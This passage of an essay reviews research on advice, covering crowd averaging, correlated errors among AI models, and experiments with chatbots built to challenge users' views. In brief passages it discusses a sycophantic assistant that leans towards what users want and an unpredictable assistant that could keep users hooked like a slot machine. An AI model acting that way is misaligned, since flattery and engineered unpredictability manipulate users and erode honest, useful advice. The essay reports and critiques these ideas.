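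The disagreeing opponent complicates the argument for surprise, because this chatbot did exactly what participants expected and still reduced hostility about as much as the disagreeing ally. Kim and colleagues point out that the reduction shrank to 1.8 points, and was no longer significant, among participants who had correctly recognised whether the chatbot agreed with them. They suggest that the chatbot's civility may have caused the reduction. This is plausible, and civility from an opponent may itself be a surprise. But only 54% of the people who talked to the disagreeing ally, and 63% of those who talked to the disagreeing opponent, recognised that it mostly disagreed. People who recognised this may differ from those who didn't, so comparing only them loses some of the protection of random assignment.

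To test the idea more directly, Kim and colleagues compared the two unexpected partners with the two expected ones. Counting the agreeing ally as zero, the calculation is

(−3.12 − 5.29)/2 − (0 − 3.02)/2 ≈ −2.7.

Unexpected partners therefore reduced hostility by 2.7 points more than expected ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9). Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison and describe it as exploratory. In the same four numbers, opponents reduced hostility by 2.6 points more than allies did, and disagreeing partners by only 0.4 points more than agreeing ones. Whether the partner was an opponent or an ally seems to have mattered about as much as whether the partner was unexpected, and disagreement itself hardly mattered.

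At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again, and none of the differences in hostility was still significant. The main difference that remained was that people who had talked to the disagreeing ally saw their party's views as further from their own. Participants were also less satisfied with all three of these conversations than with the agreeing ally, and they trusted AI less afterwards. Trust fell most after conversations with the two unexpected partners. Every participant had a conversation, so some of the immediate differences may have arisen because the agreeing ally made people more hostile.

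It is also unclear whether participants learned anything true. The researchers chose the chatbot's party and opinion at random, so a chatbot "Republican" who opposed tariffs was no evidence of what real Republicans think. Participants seem to have partly recognised this, since they rated the unexpected partners as less accurate representatives of their parties. But those who talked to an opponent who agreed with them still placed the other party's views 11 points closer to their own than did those who talked to an ally who agreed with them. People often overestimate how extreme the other party is, so this may well have moved them towards the truth. A chatbot scripted to play an unusually extreme opponent might just as easily have moved them away from it.

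Surprise can evidently change beliefs even when it carries no information, as it did with the anagrams. It helps people when they also learn something true from it, and the best evidence for this is the experiment with number rules. An adviser who tries to be surprising for its own sake can make honest objections less informative. Suppose the accountant's oldest friend, to keep her alert, began objecting at random to 30% of the plans that the friend would otherwise have approved. After an objection, the chance that her plan is bad would then rise from 20% to only 35%, instead of to 75% as it did before.

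## When is it useful for advice to vary?

Random variation makes a friend's objections less informative, but it could still be useful if the errors in several answers cancel out. Combining answers from different advisers can cancel mistakes that each would have made alone, whereas asking one unpredictable adviser repeatedly does little more than remove the mistakes that the unpredictability added.

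### What averaging removes

Suppose the accountant wants to know how many weeks she would need to find another job, and asks *n* advisers. Each adviser's error has variance *s*² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two advisers have an average correlation of *r*. Suppose also that the advisers have no shared bias, meaning that as a group they lean neither too high nor too low. If she averages their answers, the expected squared error is

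*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Asking more people reduces the second term in the brackets but not the first. If *s*² is 100, a typical adviser is off by about ten weeks. With five advisers and *r* = 0.2, the expected squared error falls to 36, or about six weeks. With *r* = 0.9, it falls only to 92, or just over nine and a half weeks, so the four extra conversations help her very little.

Now suppose she asks one adviser five times. This adviser has a lasting error with variance 100, which is the same each time, and random noise with variance 25, which depends on mood and whatever comes to mind. The average of *n* answers has an expected squared error of 100 + 25/*n*. This is 125 for one answer and 105 for five, and it stays above 100 however many times she asks.

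| Whom she asks | One answer | Average of five | Average of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different advisers, *r* = 0.2 | 100 | 36 | 20 |
| Different advisers, *r* = 0.9 | 100 | 92 | 90 |
| The same moody adviser | 125 | 105 | 100 |

An adviser with the same lasting error but no moods would score 100 the first time she asked. Averaging can undo the harm moods cause, but it is no reason to want them.

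For seven weeks in each of three years, visitors to a Dutch casino chain guessed how many objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass, and those who came closest shared €100,000. Many people guessed more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed the 1.2 million guesses and found that the average of five or even ten guesses from one player was less accurate than the average of one guess each from two players.

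Players also improved with practice. When the researchers removed this effect by taking each player's guesses in random order, an unlimited number of guesses from one player was worth about as much as one guess each from 1.5 players. The 1.5 equals 1 plus the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the lasting errors, so players' lasting errors had about twice the variance of their noise. For the moody adviser above, the same formula gives 1 + 25/100, or 1.25 advisers.

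Waiting between guesses helped somewhat. Averaging two guesses a player made at the same time reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%, while averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. Players chose when to guess, so the delay may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, if the accountant has only one friend to ask, she would probably do better to ask again next month than to repeat the question over dinner.

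The competition also shows the effect of a shared bias. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and the average guess was 86% too high. (This is the geometric mean, which is less distorted by extremely high guesses. The ordinary average was ten times the true number.) More than 160,000 people took part, and adding more people with the same bias would not have brought the average any closer to the true number.

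### When there is nothing to average

These results concern estimates. They apply only loosely to personal decisions, because "resign" and "stay" have no midpoint and nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. Some parts of the accountant's decision are estimates, such as how long her savings will last or how many firms are hiring. With the other parts, varied advisers may help by noticing different things.

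Suppose resigning on Friday would cost the accountant her annual bonus, and any one adviser has a 30% chance of thinking of this. If five advisers think independently, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five think alike, the chance stays at 30%. One mention is enough, because she can then check her contract. Varied advice helps less when she can't check what an adviser tells her, and it doesn't help if she asks five people in order to find the one who agrees with her.

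### Asking one mind twice

People can also try to produce the variety themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events and later estimate them again. Half simply gave a second estimate. The other half had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it had been too high or too low, and give a different one.

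For the students who just guessed again, averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 0.3%. For those who argued against themselves, it reduced the error by 4.1%, and averaging with another student's first estimate would have reduced it by 7.1%. Herzog and Hertwig concluded that a second opinion of one's own helps about half as much as someone else's.

Averaging helps most when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, as they did in the Suez Canal example. This happened for 7.9% of the questions when students guessed again, 13.6% when they argued against themselves, and 17.6% when the second estimate came from somebody else, so even two different people were usually wrong in the same direction.

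The advantage of arguing against oneself may come from how Herzog and Hertwig measured it. They took each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. Students who simply guessed again gave the same date 20% of the time, which counts as no improvement, and with so many zeros, the median was exactly zero for 29 of the 51 students. In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging the two guesses. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

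Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage depends on the measure. But they argued that a measure that ignores unchanged answers is no fairer, because the whole purpose of the instructions was to get people to change their answers. Both sides agree that averaging two guesses from one person helps a little, but they disagree about whether it matters that the second guess opposes the first.

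A larger experiment did not settle whether arguing against one's first estimate works better than simply guessing again. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024), 285 people estimated such things as how long a giant panda sleeps. Arguing against the first estimate was no better in the plain averages, but it was better once the researchers excluded the most extreme participants. Asking someone else was still better than asking oneself again, giving the more accurate average 5 to 9 percentage points more often.

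People can also imagine how someone they often disagree with would answer. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates* reports that this improved people's averaged estimates in five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults. It seems to help with difficult questions and do harm with easy ones, which makes sense because somebody who already knows the answer can only move away from it. The accountant may gain from doubting her guess about the job market this way, but she should not use the method on her bank balance, which she already knows.

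### How alike AI answers are

A user can easily get more answers by asking one AI model the same question several times or by asking several models, but the extra answers help only if they differ in the right way.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

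That comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Even when two answers used different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief, their typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

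Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites research by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people. They found that models' answers on standard creativity tests were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured.

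Similar wording may do no harm when the answer is right. How much averaging reduces error depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, and on factual questions they often do. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from two different models. Averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by 1.7%.

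Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of just one of them, though no mixture beat the most accurate model. They also had copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own, which removed 93% of the spread between the answers but didn't change the shared error. A user watching the debate might easily have mistaken the growing agreement for growing accuracy. All 15 models were small by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently.

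Forecasts from larger models showed a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. By the formula, averaging three models would reduce the squared error by about 15%, while averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by about 53%.

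The real gap is probably smaller. When an event happens, everyone who gave it a probability below 100% is wrong in the same direction, so errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated even between forecasters who think quite differently. The human range comes from other research and may not include this effect. The three models also all overestimated how often the events would happen, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

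Voting has the same weakness as averaging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Someone who asked all 15 would nearly always have received the right answer, but would not have known which one it was. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. This suggests that asking a second chatbot may help less as chatbots improve.

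### AI advice varies with the user

There is less research on advice than on facts and metaphors, but its findings are mostly similar. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found very similar patterns of recommendations when it replaced its main model with others, and some variation when it repeated a query. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 posts from online communities with the replies those communities had rated highest. Where the community told people to leave, the models tended to recommend communication and working through problems.

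The models in that comparison also used similar language whatever the problem. Terms from therapy and self-care, such as "boundaries" and "healing", were common in their answers on all eight topics, while the community used them heavily on some topics and hardly at all on others. The standard deviation of the terms' frequency across topics was 99% of the mean for the community and 39% of the mean for the models. Like Cheng and colleagues' comparison, this one used highly rated human replies, so advice from ordinary friends may vary less. Still, an accountant who asks four chatbots about her job may well get advice about boundaries from all four.

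AI advice varies from one user to another. In Maier and colleagues' experiment on splitting a prize with a charity, the amounts that GPT-5.5 suggested in different conversations had a standard deviation of £18.40, slightly more than the £16.30 for human advisers. The model's answer did not vary at all outside these conversations, so the variation probably came from the users. If so, users who compared their advice could find a wide range, even though each of them had heard something close to their own opinion.

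Tailoring of this kind may limit how far AI makes people think alike. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had talked to a chatbot used some of its language when they later wrote their own advice. But participants' advice did not detectably converge, even among those who had used the same company's chatbot.

An assistant that relies heavily on what users say about themselves will reproduce their inconsistency. People may describe their tolerance for financial risk differently on two occasions. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) points out that an AI adviser that ties its recommendation closely to that description can then give one person very different portfolios on different days. The investor may think the adviser is fickle or is offering a second opinion, when the portfolios differ because the investor's own answers did.

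Some variation does come from the model. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports two answers from Claude 4.7 about whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, makes a site safe. In one, Claude listed two guarantees, encryption and a check on the site's domain. In the other, it insisted that encryption was the only one. Both answers received high marks for quality. Users would have had no reason to doubt either answer on its own, but might have concluded that the question was a matter of opinion if they saw both.

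### Letting a coin decide

Chance is most clearly useful in a decision when nobody thinks the random answer contains any information. The accountant assigns heads to resigning and tails to staying, flips a coin, and gets tails. If she is disappointed, she has learned that she wants to resign.

The psychologist Mariela Jaffé and colleagues have studied coin flips as an aid to making decisions. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which people's feelings about the result of a flip reflected their earlier preferences. They argue that coins, tarot cards and the oracle at Delphi have helped people mainly by making them put a question into words and then notice their reaction to the answer. On this view, a coin flip serves as a prompt, and the person can ignore the result.

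A chatbot is badly suited to this role. Cheng, Lam and colleagues note that its specific, confident answers leave less to interpret and lean towards what the user already seems to want. A coin toss is unaffected by what the accountant wants, so half the time it gives her an answer she may dislike. A sycophantic assistant would rarely give her the unwelcome answer that is supposed to be revealing. The researchers' comparison with oracles is an argument about how people use AI, but they did not measure whether chatbots weaken anyone's ability to decide.

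The method is also limited, with or without AI, because it reveals only a person's wishes. The accountant already knows that she wishes to resign, and she would learn nothing about her savings from her relief at seeing heads. A coin is more useful to someone who has the facts but cannot tell which option they prefer.

The economist Steven Levitt studied what happens when people let a coin influence major decisions. Visitors to a website who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, flipped a virtual coin to choose between making the change and keeping things as they were, though they were free to ignore the result. Those who got "change" were more likely to make the change, and six months later they reported being happier than those who got the opposite result.

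The coin matters here because people who choose to change differ from those who don't. Since the coin fell at random, Levitt could estimate the effect of changing, among people whom the coin swayed, as

(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails),

where heads means change. For illustration, if the heads group were 0.2 points happier on a ten-point scale and ten percentage points more likely to have changed, the estimate would be 0.2/0.1, or 2 points. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the decision. If some people simply enjoyed having followed the coin's instruction, the division would magnify that small effect tenfold.

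The participants were also unusual. They had sought out a website to help with a decision they found nearly balanced, and they were willing to let a coin toss influence it. Most people asking for advice are not in that position, and neither is the accountant, who has made up her mind. Participants reported their own happiness and whether they had made the change, and many did not answer the later surveys. If those who regretted following the coin were less likely to reply, the results would make following it look better than it was.

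Even taken at face value, Levitt's result is a poor argument for random advice. It suggests that people who are torn over a big decision are too reluctant to change. If so, an adviser who consistently encouraged them to change would do better than a coin toss, which would come out against change half the time. Randomness helped Levitt separate cause from effect, but the participants seem to have gained from the push towards change, which did not need to be random.

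### What an erratic adviser costs

People know that a coin flip is random, but when an adviser is warm one day and scathing the next, like some of the systems Cai and colleagues contemplated, they have to guess what the change means. Most of the relevant research is about situations other than advice.

The closest comparison is with managers. In 2017, the management researcher Fadel Matta and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in which some students had a supervisor who was sometimes fair to them and sometimes unfair. These students showed more physiological stress than either students whose supervisor was always fair or those whose supervisor was always unfair. People can apparently adjust more easily to a supervisor they know to be unfair than to one they cannot predict.

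Supervisors give feedback and advice, so this finding may partly apply to AI assistants. But unfair treatment is worse than a brusque opinion, and an employee usually has to put up with a supervisor, while the accountant can close the app. The experiment is probably more relevant to people who depend heavily on an assistant than to those who consult one now and then.

Experiments with electric shocks show more exactly how uncertainty causes stress, though they are less like advice. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which 45 people saw one of two rocks each round and guessed whether a snake was hiding under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the hand. The chance of a snake under each rock changed every 26 to 38 rounds, so players had to keep learning over the 320 rounds.

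The researchers used each player's guesses to estimate the probability *p* that the player gave to a shock, and calculated the remaining uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.09 when *p* is 10% or 90%. Players reported the most stress when uncertainty was highest, and their pupil size and sweating followed the same pattern. The shocks also raised stress, but players who were nearly sure of a shock tended to be less tense while waiting than players who thought a shock was 50% likely.

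Some of this stress may have been useful. Players whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely were better at predicting the snakes (*r* = 0.37 for their own ratings of stress, and 0.62 for pupil size). Paying attention could improve their predictions because the probabilities could be learned. But watching an adviser closely won't help the accountant predict moods that follow no pattern. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a curt reply from a chatbot is unpleasant enough to produce a comparable reaction.

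Unpredictability might also make an assistant harder to stop using. When animals receive food after a varying number of lever presses, they press quickly and persistently, and once the food stops they keep pressing for longer than animals that received food every time. Psychologists often use this to explain why people keep playing slot machines, which also pay out unpredictably. An assistant that was usually cold and occasionally delighted with its user might be hard to stop using for a similar reason, because any message could be the one that wins its approval.

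This too is only an analogy for advice, since praise is not food and a user who gets a cold reply may leave. But if the analogy holds, a developer who tests an unpredictable assistant and sees users come back more often might conclude that they found it more helpful, when some of them were only trying to get the warm answer again.

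## What happens when an AI is built to argue with its users?

None of the experiments on blunt feedback compared plain and softened versions of the same criticism. Chatbots make that comparison much easier because researchers can instruct a single model to argue the same side in different tones. Several teams have now built *challenging AI*, systems instructed to question the user's view and offer counterarguments. Their experiments cover political opinions, office tasks, design and group decisions, but hardly any can show whether people reached better answers.

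### The same disagreement in two tones

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,035 US adults. Participants rated their position on four divisive issues: the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. They wrote a few sentences about the issue where their view was most extreme, then sent at least six messages to a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

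Three versions of the chatbot argued against the participant's view. The blunt version was firm and direct, and avoided phrases that signal openness to the other side. The receptive version acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and avoided flat negation. The third version did the same and also practised active listening, which in a text chat mostly meant asking questions. A control group had a pleasant chat with the AI about firefighters.

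The second experiment did not include the receptive version that asked no questions, so "receptive" in the table below means the version that asked questions. The figures are effect sizes (*d*) for both experiments combined, and a dash means Hruschka and Appel give no combined figure.

| Outcome | Receptive compared with control | Blunt compared with control | Receptive compared with blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
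| Less extreme view on the issue | 0.27 | 0.28 | About 0 |
| Kinder description of opponents | 0.31 | – | 0.31 |
| Warmer feelings towards opponents | 0.23 | – | 0.55 |
| Willingness to talk to the same chatbot again | – | – | 1.35 |
| Willingness to talk to a person who disagrees | – | – | 0.29 |

The blunt chatbot moderated people's views as much as the receptive one did, so the counterarguments seem to have had this effect whatever their tone. The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. In the first experiment alone, the groups did not differ significantly in how extreme their views became (*p* = 0.24).

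Hruschka and Appel measured extremity as the distance from the middle of the scale, which runs from 0 to 5, and a *d* of 0.27 is about 0.3 points. In the second experiment, extremity fell by an average of 0.63 points across all three groups, which implies that people who had only talked about firefighters also moved by about 0.4 points. This is to be expected, because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Extremity also doesn't measure accuracy, so someone who was right to begin with would count as a success after becoming less sure.

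Tone clearly affected how people felt about those who disagreed with them. Participants rated their warmth towards such a person from 0 to 100. Ratings after talking to the receptive chatbot were 0.23 standard deviations higher than in the control group, which chatted about firefighters, and 0.55 higher than after talking to the blunt chatbot, which implies that the blunt chatbot left people about 0.3 standard deviations colder than the control chat did. On the other measure, which asked whether opponents were selfish, intelligent and so on, the same calculation gives roughly no difference between the blunt chatbot and the control.

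In the first experiment, users of the chatbot that was receptive but asked no questions felt warmer towards opponents than the blunt chatbot's users did, but no warmer than the control group. This result also suggests that part of the advantage of a receptive tone may be that it avoids the harm of a blunt one.

Hruschka and Appel also found that the receptive chatbot increased *intellectual humility*, which means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge (*d* = 0.26). In the abstract, they describe this as a comparison with the blunt chatbot, but they do not specify the comparison group in the results. In the second experiment, they measured humility on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. It rose by about a quarter of a point more with the receptive chatbot than with the blunt one.

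Tone had its largest effect on whether people wanted to talk to the chatbot again. This matters to developers because a user who leaves after one blunt conversation cannot benefit from a second. Tone had a much smaller effect on willingness to talk to a human opponent, but that effect may be more useful, because a person who has become more willing to hear disagreement can benefit from it without the chatbot.

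These gains may not extend far beyond the conversation. Participants wrote more receptively when the chatbot did (*d* = 0.61 compared with the blunt version), but the groups were equally receptive in their writing when they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic. All the other measurements also came straight after the chat.

### What receptiveness consists of

The receptive chatbot's instructions came from research on arguments between people. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, which covers several studies with 17,184 participants in total, defines receptiveness as using language to show thoughtful engagement with an opposing view. The researchers trained an algorithm that scores a text by how often it uses ten kinds of wording, each with its own weight.

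| Wording | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with something the other person said | 0.263 |
| Acknowledging the other person's view | 0.255 |
| Marking a claim as opinion | 0.047 |
| Hedging | 0.037 |
| Positive emotion | 0.029 |
| Giving reasons ("because", "therefore") | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | −0.006 |
| Stating disagreement ("I don't agree") | −0.023 |
| Minimising words ("just", "only") | −0.053 |
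| Negation ("did not", "never") | −0.071 |

Acknowledgment has about 11 times the weight of stated disagreement, and giving reasons barely affects the score. On this evidence, people can disagree openly and explain why without seeming closed to the other view, as long as they also show they have understood it.

Hedging contributes much less to receptiveness than acknowledgment does, and it can mislead. If the frank friend knows what the accountant has saved, saying that the money "might perhaps" run out in two months would mislead her. The friend could keep most of the receptiveness and all of the information by saying, "I understand why you want to get out of that office. Your savings will last two months."

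In experiments with political opponents, training one person to write receptively made the other write more receptively too. They also judged each other and, to some extent, each other's side more favorably. The effect went beyond copying; for example, when one person hedged, the other might become more likely to express agreement. These results are good for people who have to get along after an argument, but they don't show that anyone made a better decision, which is what the accountant needs.

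### When an adversarial tone makes little difference

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) found less difference between tones. Of its 527 US participants, 469 argued about a political issue with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to defend their own view and others argue against it. The chatbot always argued the opposite side from the participant. The adversarial version used phrases such as "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. The collaborative version used phrases such as "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground.

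The chatbot really contradicted only the people who defended their own view. After the conversation, they saw less difference between people who shared their view and people who opposed it. This perceived difference shrank by 0.34 standard deviations with the adversarial chatbot and by 0.27 with the collaborative one, which is too close to tell apart. They also moved further towards the other side than people who defended their view in an essay (*d* = 0.43), though the essay groups were very small.

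Tone did matter for people who argued against their own view, whose attitudes towards the other side improved more with the collaborative chatbot (*d* = 0.26). But the chatbot in these conversations was defending what the participant already believed, so the result is not evidence about how to contradict someone.

The tone of disagreement may have mattered to Hruschka and Appel's participants and not to Zhu and colleagues' participants for several reasons. "No offense, but" is a mild way to introduce disagreement, and both forms of the chatbot ended by commenting on the merits of what the participant had argued. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot had instructions to avoid that kind of acknowledgment. Also, if the participants were spread evenly, fewer than 120 of those defending their own view encountered each tone, so Zhu and colleagues could easily have missed a small difference.

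The improvement did not last. Two weeks later, 350 participants returned to argue about a different issue, and those who had defended their own view started out as hostile to the other side as before. Zhu and colleagues point out that people may have kept some warmth towards opponents on the first issue, since the second measurement was about opponents on the new one. But one argument with a chatbot evidently did not make them more charitable in general.

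### Unpleasantness without advice

Some defenders of harshness think it keeps people alert. A 2018 experiment by Spatola and colleagues tested this with a humanoid robot that gave no advice. Futurism reports that 58 young adults did the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters. This is hard when the word "green" appears in red, because people have to suppress the urge to read it. Everyone did the task alone, then again either alone or with the robot in the room.

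The robot's personality came only from a short conversation before the task. According to *Being watched by a cranky robot might help you focus* (2018), participants asked it a series of prepared questions, and it gave either friendly or abrasive answers. It then stood 1.5 metres away and watched them for 60% of the task. Inverse's *Early Evidence Suggests Robots Would Make Mean, Effective Teachers* reports that only people with the abrasive robot improved. People with the friendly robot did no better than those who worked alone.

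The researchers think the abrasive robot made people more alert. It moved the same way during the task in both cases, so the difference came from what participants had learned about it earlier. But the 58 participants were split into three groups, so each had only about 20 people. Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues later reported, in *The Presence of a Humanoid Robot Can Be Detrimental to Human Performance*, that a robot's presence can also make people worse at a task that requires attention.

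Even if the result is sound, it probably applies to few of the situations where people want advice. People do well on the Stroop task by concentrating on one thing and ignoring everything else. The Israeli medical teams had to notice unexpected symptoms, share information and ask for help, and they did worse after hearing an expert insult them. Choosing whether to resign is much more like diagnosing a patient than naming colours. Workplace Insight's *People might be more productive when supervised by a bad robot* reports that the researchers did not think the finding necessarily applied to other tasks. Spatola told Inverse that the long-term effects were unknown, and called the idea of using threatening robots in classrooms Orwellian.

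### More changed minds, less trust

A chatbot that constantly opposes its users has drawbacks even when it is polite. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each student spent about five minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The chatbot either opposed whatever the student argued, supported it, or gave one argument on each side. The opposing chatbot was fairly polite, and its replies began with something like "I understand, but I disagree, because...".

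| Chatbot | Students who changed their position | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the student | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Gave both sides | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Supported the student | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |

The opposing chatbot changed more minds than the balanced one, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference from the supportive chatbot narrowly missed significance, although the article's summary describes both as significant. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" also counted as a change of position. A third of the students changed their position even after talking to a chatbot that kept telling them they were right, which suggests that many did not hold a firm view. The accountant's plan to resign is probably harder to change than the students' views were.

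Song and colleagues then had each student discuss the topic with a research assistant, who disagreed at first and gradually moved towards consensus. Students who had talked to the supportive chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with this person, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one. Open disagreement was about equally rare in every group, so the opposing chatbot did not make students more argumentative. The researchers analysed the 502 exchanges as if they were independent, but they came from only 83 people, so the result overstates how certain the difference in agreement is.

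Trust fell with the opposing chatbot, as it did when Kim and colleagues' political chatbots took unexpected stances. Some students praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning. Three found it pushy or rigid, and two complained that it was inconsistent. One of them wrote that it "changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". The chatbot had instructions to oppose whatever the student argued, so when a student changed sides, it had to change sides too, which looked to the student as if it had no opinion of its own.

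A fall in trust may not be bad if people trusted the chatbot too much before. But students trusted the opposing chatbot less because of how it behaved, and they had no reason to think its individual arguments were worse than the balanced chatbot's. Someone who stops trusting an adviser for this reason might ignore it when its objection is right.

### Critics for work and design

An AI can also challenge its own suggestions. In *"It makes you think"*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested *provocations*, short notes that criticise an AI's suggestion or propose an alternative. They gave 24 experienced spreadsheet users a tool that suggested criteria for choosing either charities to fund or bad films for a family evening. Half the participants also saw a provocation next to each criterion, such as a note that a more detailed grant proposal does not guarantee success.

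Some participants who thought aloud as they worked said the provocations had made them think. One had not considered that a new charity would have no track record. Another decided that box-office takings showed a film's popularity rather than its quality. These are real improvements in reasoning, similar to what a thoughtful colleague might contribute.

The comparison between the groups is much less encouraging, because provocations had no significant effect on how varied the shortlists were, how often people reflected aloud, how many actions they took or how reflective they rated themselves. The shortlists did vary more with provocations, and a larger study might confirm this. But the researchers didn't measure whether the lists were better, and they had told participants that there was no correct solution.

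One result suggests that provocations could make users less careful, which is the opposite of their purpose. People who saw provocations agreed less that they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1, compared with 4.1 for those who saw none, where 4 means "agree"). They also gave higher ratings to the statement that the system "provides security". Drosos and colleagues tested more than 30 questionnaire items, so a few differences could have appeared by chance. If these are real, a likely explanation is that when a tool criticises its own suggestions, users get the impression that somebody has already checked them.

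Users may also learn to skip such notes. One participant said they were used to ignoring warning text, and participants compared provocations to cookie notices and other warnings that people routinely dismiss. Experts may be harder to help than novices. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (von Davier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how people responded to two tools that question their users, one for interpreting art and one for spotting privacy risks. People who knew the subject well sometimes found the questions condescending or redundant, while novices sometimes overestimated the tools' expertise. About a dozen people used each tool, and the study did not measure how common these reactions were.

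Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, went further and made the AI openly antagonistic. They asked 45 design students to improve a local government website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their work unaided, 15 followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and 15 received objections from an AI agent, each in the voice of a particular group, such as city staff or older residents. The agent was given much the same instructions as the second group.

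| | Unaided review | Written guidance | Antagonistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students with the agent edited more ideas than those who worked unaided, but not significantly more than those with written guidance. Most of the extra editing seems to come from considering other people's objections, and a page of instructions was nearly enough to prompt that. The agent may have helped students find objections they would have missed. For instance, it objected that older residents might not use smartphones or computers, and one student changed a chatbot meant to answer every question into one that referred people to the city's call centre.

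The students did not seem to need the hostility. One said, "I felt I skipped the aggressive tone and was focusing on the information." Another felt that the agent had criticised everything and made the earlier work seem worthless. On average, the students enjoyed using the agent, perhaps because they had some control. They could discard its objections and mark parts of the design that they did not want criticised. Eleven of the 15 protected an idea this way. This respects the user's choice, but it also lets people shield the idea that most needs criticism.

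The students rated how well they had met the goals, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Han and Martelaro did not have anyone else judge the designs, so it is unclear whether more editing led to better designs or students gave in to objections that few real residents would make.

### Dissent in unequal groups

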